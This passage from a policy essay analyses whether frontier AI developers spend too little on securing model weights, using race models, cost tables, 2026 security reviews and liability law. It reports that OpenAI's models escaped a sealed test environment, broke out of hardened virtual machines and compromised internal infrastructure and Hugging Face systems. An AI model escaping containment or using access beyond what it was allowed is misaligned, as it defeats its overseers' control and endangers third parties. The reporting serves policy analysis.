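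| Expected lead without the control | Chance that the rival releases first, without and with the control | Value of the lead given up | Total cost of the control | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 0% and 0% | $0 | $20 million | Buy |
| 12 weeks | 0% and 15% | $150 million | $170 million | Buy |
| 6 weeks | 20% and 45% | $250 million | $270 million | Don't buy |

The control and the danger are the same in every row. If a theft would also cost everyone else $5 billion, the control saves $1.2 billion in total. Society would therefore want it in all three cases, even if the $250 million were a real loss rather than mostly a gain for the rival.

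A developer with a close rival also has less of a lead to protect. Suppose a theft would wipe out the whole lead, and the control sets the developer back 5.2 weeks but cuts the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. With a lead of 26 weeks, the control saves 5.2 weeks on average, so it breaks even. With a lead of eight weeks, it saves only 1.6. A developer that considers only its lead would therefore accept strong security when it is far ahead and refuse it in a close race.

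### A formal model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how such a race affects caution in general. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so more caution lowers a team's score. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

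A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the next team, Δ:

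s = Δ/e,

or full safety if Δ is larger than e. To overtake, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, which would then be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is the better choice whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader can't afford to be any safer than that. If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6, but a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.2.

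Adding teams makes a disaster more likely, because the top two will probably be closer in skill. When μ and e both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The chance is lower when there is less enmity (e). It is also lower when μ is larger, because differences in skill then matter more and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

Ignorance also lowers the risk of disaster. With two teams, the chance would be 50% instead of 67% if neither knew its own capability or its rival's. Good security makes it harder for rivals to find out how far ahead a developer is, so it might make the race slightly less intense. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also hinder the trust teams would need for any agreement to slow down.

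These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single race in which only the winner's carelessness matters, whereas a thief can steal weights from a developer in second place. It also leaves out monetary costs, so a security measure resembles s only to the extent that it slows the developer down. An isolated network probably does, but a second login factor hardly does.

The model may also be too optimistic about security, because in it a disaster hurts the winner as much as anyone. In practice, a developer whose weights are stolen may keep most of its prize while other people suffer. If winning and then having the weights stolen were still better for a developer than coming second, the second team would give up all protection if that were enough to win. That would limit the leader's protection to the size of its lead, so it would be 0.3 in the example instead of 0.6. A close race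 therefore reduces security more when other people bear the losses from theft.

### What developers gave up in 2026

Anthropic has started to measure the cost of isolated networks, one of the most disruptive security measures. In May 2026, it noted in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, that early discussions had made it doubt that such networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It moved the deadline for the first phase of this work from mid-May to the end of September so that it could strengthen its existing systems first.

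By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices. Most of the effort went into test environments, where it ran workloads to see how much the practices would reduce productivity, but it gave no figure for the loss. It had not concentrated on matching physical security. It planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. Those systems are probably easier to isolate than research, because they only need to receive questions and send back answers, while researchers keep changing what they do.

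OpenAI tightened its security more hurriedly. In the summer of 2026, it disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. It paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August. OpenAI wrote that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

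In October OpenAI went further and ended internet access for frontier models during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company then had its strongest models attack the new offline environment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet, and OpenAI resumed training with stronger defences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, makes this kind of containment a standard part of research.

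A leading developer can evidently keep training without live internet access, which many researchers might have thought too great a handicap. However, OpenAI was mainly trying to contain its models rather than prevent theft. Blocking outgoing traffic helps with both, but OpenAI's experience is little evidence of how burdensome it would be to vet suppliers or keep most employees away from the weights. OpenAI also acted after its own embarrassing incident, when its private reasons to improve security were unusually strong.

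The clearest case of a developer trading speed for the security of its weights came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident had prompted the delay. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) adds that more than 100 technical employees moved from teams that advance model capabilities to safety-related projects.

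Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, the delay equals almost half of the gap between American rivals, but only about an eighth to a quarter of the gap with China. A developer therefore loses much less ground if the other American developers delay too. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, but that lead does little to reassure a company worried about its American rivals. OpenAI's own pauses may have reduced the ground Anthropic lost by delaying.

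A six-week delay can also set a developer back by less than six weeks of progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thought this slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway, which outsiders can't easily check.

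Keeping a finished model from its researchers would set a developer back more. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make further models more capable. Lifland's team estimated that such a wait, maintained throughout a period of very rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These are medians of very wide ranges, but they suggest that a developer should worry more about controls that stop its researchers from using the newest model than about security work that postpones one training run.

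Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have thought, like Lifland, that the delay would cost little. But the rise makes it hard to argue that a rich developer can't afford any delay for security.

So the leading developers can absorb a delay of some weeks and reassign a hundred or more engineers. Nobody has shown that they could implement SL4 or SL5 protection without falling behind, and the one experiment designed to measure this has not produced a public number. A smaller developer might not be able to do even what Anthropic did, since 150 engineers could be most of its staff.

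### Could better security make the race worse?

If a rival can steal the winner's weights, winning a race brings only a brief advantage and losing does little lasting harm. Good security widens the gap between winning and losing, so it gives every developer more reason to hurry and to skimp on other precautions. On this view, a government that helps its developers protect their weights may also encourage them and their foreign rivals to race.

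The counterargument is that a developer can also lose its lead through theft. A rival that steals the leader's current model narrows the gap, which leaves the leader less time to be careful.

Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out theft, but a small change allows for both effects. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake is 0.4. Suppose the loser has an even chance of stealing the winner's model, and that each then gets 0.75, halfway between the values of winning and losing. Winning is worth 0.875 on average instead of 1, and losing is worth 0.625 instead of 0.5. The second team has less to gain by overtaking, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.7.

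Suppose the second team has also stolen an earlier model, halving the lead to 0.1. The leader can then sustain a safety level of only 0.35, below the 0.4 it could sustain if theft were impossible. If the earlier theft had cut the lead by only a quarter, the leader could sustain 0.525, and better security would have made the race more dangerous. With these numbers, the break-even point is a loss of about 43% of the lead.

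How much the leader would lose from a real theft depends largely on how many chips and engineers the thief has. The first effect also occurs only if the racers expect theft. A company that believes its weights are safe will race for the full prize even if a thief is about to steal them.

The argument seems most relevant to a race between countries. An American developer competes mainly with other American developers, which are unlikely to break into its data centre, so keeping out a foreign intelligence service barely changes what it gains by beating them. Weak security might slow a race between countries somewhat, but it would do so by letting a hostile state, and perhaps criminals too, steal the model.

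## Do frontier developers in fact spend too little on protecting weights?

A developer with low security may still be spending enough, because stronger protection might cost more than the thefts it would prevent. To prove underinvestment, one would have to identify a measure the developer has left out and show that it costs less than the expected losses it would prevent, both to the developer and to others. That comparison has to count lost research time as well as money. Nobody has measured the breach function or the externality ratio for a frontier developer, so the evidence comes from outside reviews and what the companies disclose about their defences and finances.

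### The December 2026 reviews

The reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 became public on 4 December 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported them. According to Faisal, the newspaper got the rating from two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined the two companies' security, told the newspaper that they had not even fully reached SL3, which is "well below what you need" against a state as capable as China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the danger and what they spend on security. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

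Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The complaint is fair, but the reviews could have erred in either direction, since an outsider can overlook a weakness as easily as a control. Reuters could not independently verify the report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) also points out that the rating applies to the companies, not to their models. A company could sensibly give much stronger protection to an unreleased model that finds flaws in encryption than to a model it is about to retire.

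Rosen thinks the companies would need to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, and accepts that this could slow model development. So the companies could evidently do more, but whether they should depends on how much these measures would cost and how many thefts they would stop.

### Which thieves the defences are meant to stop

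Anthropic's own account matches the reviews on the main point. The company protects its more capable models at ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, a scale that differs from RAND's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, says ASL-3 security is meant to stop most attackers outside governments, including criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and industrial spies. It is not meant to stop state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic writes that defending against states and such insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

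The August edition kept these exclusions. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document, Anthropic added that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet stop such attackers. The company also said it was investing heavily in being able to stop them.

Anthropic's exclusion of "sophisticated" insiders covers more people than the word suggests. Anthropic introduced this exclusion in May 2025, shortly before it first applied ASL-3 to a model. Until then, it had excluded only insiders compromised by a state. A sophisticated insider is now anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. That includes ordinary engineers whose jobs give them such access and, read literally, may include some employees of the cloud companies whose machines run Anthropic's models. RAND's SL3, however,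 is supposed to stop an insider with real access. If Anthropic's defences do only what the company claims, they fall short of full SL3, as Rosen said.

Anthropic still has many controls that would hinder these attackers. A second employee has to approve access to the weights, staff devices run only approved software, and the network limits how fast data can leave. Administrators of its cloud systems must log in again every hour. The August edition again listed ten such controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

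The other large developers are also paying attention to spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, put an FBI veteran in charge of corporate security and closed off parts of its offices. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff, and it warned investors that people keep applying to work there under false identities.

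These measures show effort, but a company with turnstiles may still be unable to stop a state from stealing its weights. Developers that have said whom they want to stop have mostly named less capable attackers than states. In 2025, xAI set a goal of preventing theft by a motivated non-state attacker. Google's SL2-based recommendation for models with dangerous hacking or biological skills is also meant mainly to stop criminals and insiders.

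Anthropic promises protection against criminals and commercial rivals, whose thefts could cost it money, but not against states, which might steal the weights without costing it anything. A company that ignores losses to others would be expected to do this, but so would a company that counts every loss and finds states too expensive to stop. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to find a developer that has declined to adopt a fairly cheap defence against states.

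In August, Anthropic gave several reasons why the problem would get harder. Its models run on more and more machines, and the quality of the machine owners' security varies. AI also strengthens attackers faster than defenders can respond. And as developers block other ways of getting unrestricted use of a model, such as distillation and fraudulent accounts, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. A developer has a strong commercial reason to block distillation, but doing so may push determined thieves towards the weights. Unless the developer also strengthens the protection of its weights, the public bears some of the added risk.

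### What the companies spend and what they could afford

Neuberger's comparison of words and spending would be far more persuasive with a dollar figure. Anthropic's security drive in spring 2026 provides a very rough one, since the reassigned engineers' time cost about $37.5 million on the earlier assumptions. By Lelarge's version of the 37% ceiling, a company that cared only about profit would spend that much only if its expected loss without the work were at least $102 million, such as a 10% chance of losing a little over $1 billion.

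So spending on this one project doesn't look too low, judged by the company's own interests. But the engineers also worked on reliability and privacy, and better security protects customer data and research ideas as well as weights, so only part of the $37.5 million belongs in the comparison. The company had its regular security budget on top of that amount.

A shortage of cash doesn't explain why Anthropic spends no more than it does on protecting its weights. By October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. If SL5 facilities cost $40 billion, which fits Nevo's rough estimate, they would add 5% to that commitment. Anthropic could afford them, but they might still be a waste of money.

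The standard model assumes a company that cares only about profit, an assumption that does not fully fit Anthropic. *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters through a special share that pays them nothing. They could therefore spend more on security than would maximize profit, and other shareholders would find it hard to stop them.

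How much difference would that make? Let a be the share of the external loss that a developer counts as if it were its own. With the simplest breach function, the shortfall in spending is then at least

1 − √((1 + aγ)/(1 + γ)).

If the external loss is ten times the private loss and the developer ignores all of the external loss, the minimum shortfall in spending is 70%. The minimum falls to 57% if the developer counts a tenth of the external loss and to 26% if it counts half, so a developer that sincerely cares about the public could still spend much too little.

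Mowshowitz doubts that this concern is very strong. In Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety and presents automating AI research as essential to keeping up with rivals. But a prospectus is written for investors, and a month later Anthropic delayed its next training run, partly to improve the security of its weights.

In February, Anthropic judged that its work as a whole passes "a societal cost-benefit test", citing low risks and the useful things a leading position lets it do. Even if this is right, Anthropic could still be spending too little on security, because work that does more good than harm can still lack protections that would be worth their price.

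### What breaches have cost other companies

Studies of ordinary breaches suggest that companies often lose less than you might guess. Romanosky's *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016) examined more than 12,000 incidents and found that a typical one cost the company less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its annual revenue. For a developer with annual revenue of $65 billion, 0.4% is $260 million.

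The evidence from share prices is similar. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What Is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, found that attacks hurt companies' share prices when the thieves took customers' financial information but seemed to have little effect otherwise. Weights are not customers' financial information, so if investors reacted to a theft of weights as they did to attacks that took no such information, the theft would have little effect on the developer's share price.

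Investors might well react differently, because most companies in such studies didn't lose a copy of their main product. A 1% fall in the shares of a developer worth $1.5 trillion would cost its owners $15 billion, almost 60 times the estimate based on revenue. The larger figure would apply to a secret theft by a state only if investors learned of it.

Whether there is a shortfall depends largely on which of these figures is used. The next table shows how large the loss from a theft must be before a security measure is worth buying. The costs are annual and include the value of any lost research time.

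| Cost of the measure | If it cuts the yearly chance of theft by 1 percentage point | By 5 points | By 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 billion | $1 billion | $250 million |
| $500 million | $50 billion | $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $5 billion | $500 billion | $100 billion | $25 billion |

Suppose a theft would cost everyone else $20 billion, as in the earlier examples. If the developer would lose $260 million, only one of the nine measures is worth buying out of self-interest, while five are worth buying for society as a whole. If the developer would lose $15 billion, it would buy five out of self-interest, and society would want only one more, even though the external loss is the same.

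We can't tell from breach studies which case is closer to the truth. They cover incidents that somebody discovered and disclosed, mostly involving personal data, where the company has legal duties and angry customers. A company that loses trade secrets may never connect a competitor's later success with the theft. The figure of 0.4% of revenue is therefore a poor guide to how much a developer could lose if a commercial rival took its weights, and it may even overstate the loss if a spy agency took them and kept quiet.

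### Why the lack of confirmed thefts proves little

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Several incidents since then have exposed weaknesses at the leading developers, though none is a confirmed theft of frontier weights.

In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. For roughly two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out, and that nobody took weights. But the access had already been open for several weeks, and Anthropic found out through an outside tip.

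CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had also been breached, by researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's own models had already compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure during the escape that led to its summer pauses. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Getting into a company is much easier than copying out several terabytes unnoticed. Systems that hold weights should also have further barriers around them, but a state intelligence service has more people and patience than a small firm.

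Thefts can stay out of the public record because the developer doesn't notice them or doesn't disclose them. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models, which RAND counted, became known because the weights spread openly. An intelligence agency that wanted a model for its own use would avoid spreading the weights. We can therefore learn more from the public record about careless or idealistic leakers than about spies.

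We can learn little from the lack of reported thefts. Suppose we observe five developers for three years, or 15 company-years, and at the start think it equally likely that each developer's yearly chance of having its weights stolen is 1% or 10%.

| | Yearly chance of theft 1% | Yearly chance of theft 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no public theft if every theft comes out | 86% | 21% |
| Chance of no public theft if one in five comes out | 97% | 74% |

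If every theft became public, three years without a reported theft would lower the probability of the more alarming theory from 50% to about 19%. If only one in five became public, the probability would fall only to 43%. An absence of reports is some evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence when most thefts stay secret, because it is then nearly as likely in a dangerous world as in a fairly safe one.

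Silence doesn't show that thefts have happened, either. Nor does a longer list of disclosed incidents mean that a company has worse security, since it may just disclose more of them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomes how much Anthropic voluntarily disclosed in August, and had expected mistakes at least as bad. But he can only presume that Anthropic isn't leaving out the worst ones.

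### The sceptical case

Dourado (2012), in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, a working paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argued that people often assert a market failure in cybersecurity without demonstrating it. An external loss doesn't prove that a company spends too little, since it may already have bought, for its own reasons, every measure that would be worth buying for society. The developer in the table that stands to lose $15 billion comes close to having done so.

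The sceptic's argument is partly convincing when applied to weights. Developers have valuable secrets, plenty of money and visible security programmes. When reviews find that they fall short of SL4, the reason may simply be that SL4 is very expensive. No developer can buy SL5 yet, because parts of it have not been invented.

The external loss may also be smaller than the warnings imply. In February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet help well-resourced groups create new biological or chemical weapons. That judgement was about the model's abilities, so it would also hold if the weights were stolen. Anthropic's reassurance about known weapons, however, assumed that filters and access controls were working, and a thief with the weights could escape both. Newer models are also much better at hacking, so Opus 4.6 is no longer the best guide to what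 a thief could get.

Neuberger's complaint about words and spending is hard to dismiss on this point. A developer that tells the public its models could cause catastrophes contradicts itself if it tells its security team that a theft would do little harm. Google and Anthropic also recommend roughly SL4 to the whole industry for models that can automate AI research, which implies that such protection would be worth its cost if everyone had it.

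OpenAI wants governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. If its private incentives were already strong enough, the rule would add little to its own security. But it might want the rule for other reasons, such as making its rivals bear the same costs. A large company may also find compliance easier than a small one.

The sceptic's case is weaker for thefts by states than for ordinary breaches. A shop that loses its customers' card numbers usually hears about it from the customers or their banks, and pays at least some of the cost. A developer may never hear about a theft by an intelligence agency. If it doesn't, investors and customers have nothing to react to, so the externality doesn't depend on a subtle estimate of how they would react. It remains uncertain whether any defence against such a thief is cheap enough to be worth buying.

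Restricting insiders' access may be the best candidate because, as Brundage argued, good software could spare researchers most of the inconvenience. It would also leave fewer people for a foreign agency to recruit or blackmail. If this cost a developer $50 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point, it would be worth the money whenever a theft did more than $5 billion of damage. But a company that expected to lose $260 million from the theft would save only $2.6 million a year on average, so it would have no financial reason to restrict access.

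These numbers are guesses, and a developer may find that it can't do without the last few dozen people with access. But it could replace the guesses fairly easily, because it knows, or could find out, how many people can access its weights and what it would cost to halve that number.

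## Would liability and insurance close the gap?

A developer that had to compensate everyone harmed by a theft would count their losses as its own, so it would buy the amount of security that is best for society even if it cared only about profit. Partial liability can also lead a developer to buy more security. In the earlier example, a theft costs the developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and a $3 billion security package cuts the chance of theft by 60 percentage points. The developer will buy the package if it expects to pay more than 15% of the harm to others.

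Under a liability approach, the government doesn't have to decide which security measures a developer should install. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

### Shavell's four tests

Economists have a standard way to compare lawsuits after an accident with safety rules that apply beforehand. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argued that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

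A developer knows its own systems best, which is a reason to hold it liable. But intelligence agencies know more than developers about what foreign spies can do and which companies they are targeting. A developer that knows little about an attacker can't prepare well for an attack, even if it fears a lawsuit.

Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand in October 2026, could compensate the victims of most crimes, but no developer could pay for the worst catastrophes. A company that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause is called judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit deters it only up to the value of what it owns.

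The strongest objection to liability for stolen weights is that developers may never be sued. If an intelligence agency copies a model and keeps the theft secret, its victims won't know that they have anyone to sue.

Liability usually costs less to administer than inspection, because courts cost little until somebody sues, while inspectors must be paid every year even if nothing is stolen. The saving is probably small here, though, because there are only a handful of frontier developers to inspect and a lawsuit over a major attack with a stolen model would be long and expensive.

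Shavell (1984) used a formal model in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* and found that combining liability with regulation is generally better than relying on either one. In the model, regulators make mistakes because they lack information, while companies take too little care because they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

### What a victim would have to prove

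According to Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. (A tort is a wrong for which the victim can sue.) The victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Product liability, the body of law on defective goods, wouldn't help because it covers only products that a company sells or distributes, and a developer does neither with weights stolen from its servers.

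A developer can't avoid liability simply by blaming the thief. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 Florida case in which the court recognised that whoever holds anthrax has a duty to guard it against theft and criminal use. Under a similar principle in the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a crime doesn't excuse someone whose conduct was careless because it created the risk of that crime.

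Weights that could help someone make a biological weapon resemble anthrax in this respect, but the comparison hasn't been tested in court. The lawsuits from 2025 and 2026 that Ramakrishnan lists are mostly about suicides and killings that families blame on chatbots, and none is about stolen weights. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five of the earliest cases. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland it was still unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm.

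Victims would also have to establish what reasonable care requires. According to an explainer in Lawfare, industry standards can strongly influence courts on this, so a developer at SL3 could point out that its competitors are no better and that no frontier developer can stop the most capable states. That may not be a complete defence, since a court can find an activity too dangerous to carry on at all. Ramakrishnan cites a 1951 English case in which a judge said that cricket should not be played on a ground if it can't be played there without substantial risk.

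Proving that the carelessness caused the theft may be harder. Suppose the weights were stolen after a developer left out a control that would have cut the chance of theft from 80% to 50%. The control would have prevented only 30 of every 80 thefts, so it probably wouldn't have prevented this one. If victims must show that the control would more likely than not have stopped the thief, they will lose, and a developer would never owe damages for leaving out a single measure that removes less than half the risk, however cheap the measure was. The $3 billion package would meet this standard, because it would have prevented 60 of every 80 thefts.

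Courts are often more generous to plaintiffs than this, especially when the carelessness is obvious. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeals court ruled in 1998 that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

Victims still have to connect the stolen model to their injury, and the developer has no record of what a thief does with a copy. The victim of a cyberattack would have to show that the attackers used this model, not an open-weight one or another company's, and that they couldn't have done the same damage without it. In lawsuits over the drug DES, courts let plaintiffs recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market share. Applying that rule to stolen weights would make developers pay even if their own weights were never stolen.

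Some victims may have no claim even if they can prove all this. The general duty of care covers injuries to people and damage to property, but Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law protects against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, which could exclude many fraud victims. When a theft harms national security, no ordinary plaintiff can sue for the loss, though a government could impose fines.

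Liability is therefore best suited to cases where a criminal uses stolen weights to cause physical harm that investigators can trace. It is least useful against secret theft by a state, which developers also have the least reason of their own to prevent.

### Bills that would change the rules

Congress could remove some of these obstacles, but the proposals so far mainly concern how models behave. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would let people sue AI developers under principles drawn from product liability, so it might not cover stolen weights either. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarising a Reuters report). They had not published a text, so it was unclear whether the duty would extend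 to storing the weights safely. The draft would also override state AI laws. In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Ramakrishnan warns that fear of liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks, and easier lawsuits could add to that fear. A record of careful testing can help a company in court, but it can also show that the company knew about the danger. A developer that searches its old access logs might discover a theft that nobody else would have noticed, and so create the evidence for a lawsuit against itself. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to the other forms of liability but concludes that liability alone is inadequate. He wants the government or neutral experts to check developers' precautions in advance.

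### When the harm is larger than the company

If a theft does harm H, the developer has assets A, and the chance that a court holds it liable is q, the developer's expected liability is

q × the smaller of H and A.

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from the AI policy writer Dean Ball. Someone uses a released Anthropic model to carry out a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when Anthropic is worth only $800 billion. If we assume a 10% chance that a court holds the company liable, it can expect to pay $80 billion, or 1.6% of the harm. If the model had been stolen instead, the victims would have more to prove, so the chance might well be below 10%.

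The table applies the same 10% to other cases.

| Harm to others | Expected liability of a developer worth $800 billion | Expected liability of a developer worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $2 billion (10% of the harm) | $1 billion (5%) |
| $500 billion | $50 billion (10%) | $1 billion (0.2%) |
| $5 trillion | $80 billion (1.6%) | $1 billion (0.02%) |

The larger developer could pay the full $20 billion, but its expected liability of $2 billion is too little to justify the $3 billion package. For harms of this size, making lawsuits more likely to succeed matters more than making developers richer or better insured.

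An expected liability of $80 billion would still lead a developer to spend more on security. If the theft would also cost it $15 billion in lost business, the liability would raise its private loss from $15 billion to $95 billion. With the simplest breach function, a developer that was already spending something on security would then spend at least two and a half times as much. But the smallest possible shortfall would shrink only from about 95% to about 86%.

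Baker thinks a company would go bankrupt well before the damages reached its market value, since much of that value is goodwill, and therefore caps the company's loss at $400 billion. If the disaster has a one-in-10,000 chance, the company's expected loss is $40 million, while society's is $500 million. In Baker's model, the company spends $13.3 million on safety, but society would want it to spend $35.2 million.

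This calculation assumes that the company always pays. If there is only a 10% chance that a court holds it liable, its expected loss falls to $4 million. By Baker's formula, its first dollar of safety spending would then save only about 46 cents, so liability would give it no reason to spend anything.

A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them can't pay, much as American insurers cover a failed insurer's claims through associations. Developers would have a reason to monitor one another's security, which would be useful when a thief can choose the worst-protected developer. But the careless developer couldn't lose more than it owns, and even the whole industry might not have enough money to cover the damages. For comparison, the proposal cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16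 trillion.

### Negligence or strict liability?

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm from a theft however careful it had been. Victims wouldn't need to show what reasonable care required or that better security would have stopped the thief. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should apply strict liability to building powerful systems that nobody understands, as American law already does for other abnormally dangerous activities. He also thinks negligence law focuses too much on individual precautions and too little on whether a company should be doing something so dangerous at all.

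Ramakrishnan replies that juries can consider that too, as the cricket case suggests, and that strict liability would discourage useful work. A developer gets only part of the benefit of a model that diagnoses diseases, so if it had to pay for every mistake, it might withhold the model. This objection is weaker for theft, because customers can keep using a model while the developer guards its weights better. However, a developer might respond to strict liability by not building the most dangerous models, or by building them in another country.

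Strict liability also doesn't settle who pays. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility for harm can be divided among the model's maker, a cloud provider and others. If a thief copied the weights from a cloud provider's machines, the provider and the model's maker would probably blame each other.

Ramakrishnan's other objection is that a developer may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. The table completes one of the article's examples, in which a catastrophe would do $200 billion of harm and the developer has $5 billion in assets. For negligence law, the table assumes that the court requires the advanced programme and always holds a developer that does less liable.

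| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's total cost under strict liability | Developer's total cost under negligence | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $1.05 billion |
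| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced one, because spending another $40 million frees it from an expected liability of $50 million. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can use this argument to persuade its managers.

The comprehensive programme would be best for society, but the developer wouldn't adopt it even if a court required it. The developer would have to pay $200 million to avoid liability, so it would choose the basic programme at a total cost of $60 million and risk the lawsuit. When a developer can't pay for the harm, a court that demands too much may therefore get less security than one that demands a moderate amount.

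### Damages for a near miss

Weil proposes to address the judgment-proof problem by making a company pay, while it still has the money, for a catastrophe it risked but did not cause. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victims' own losses.

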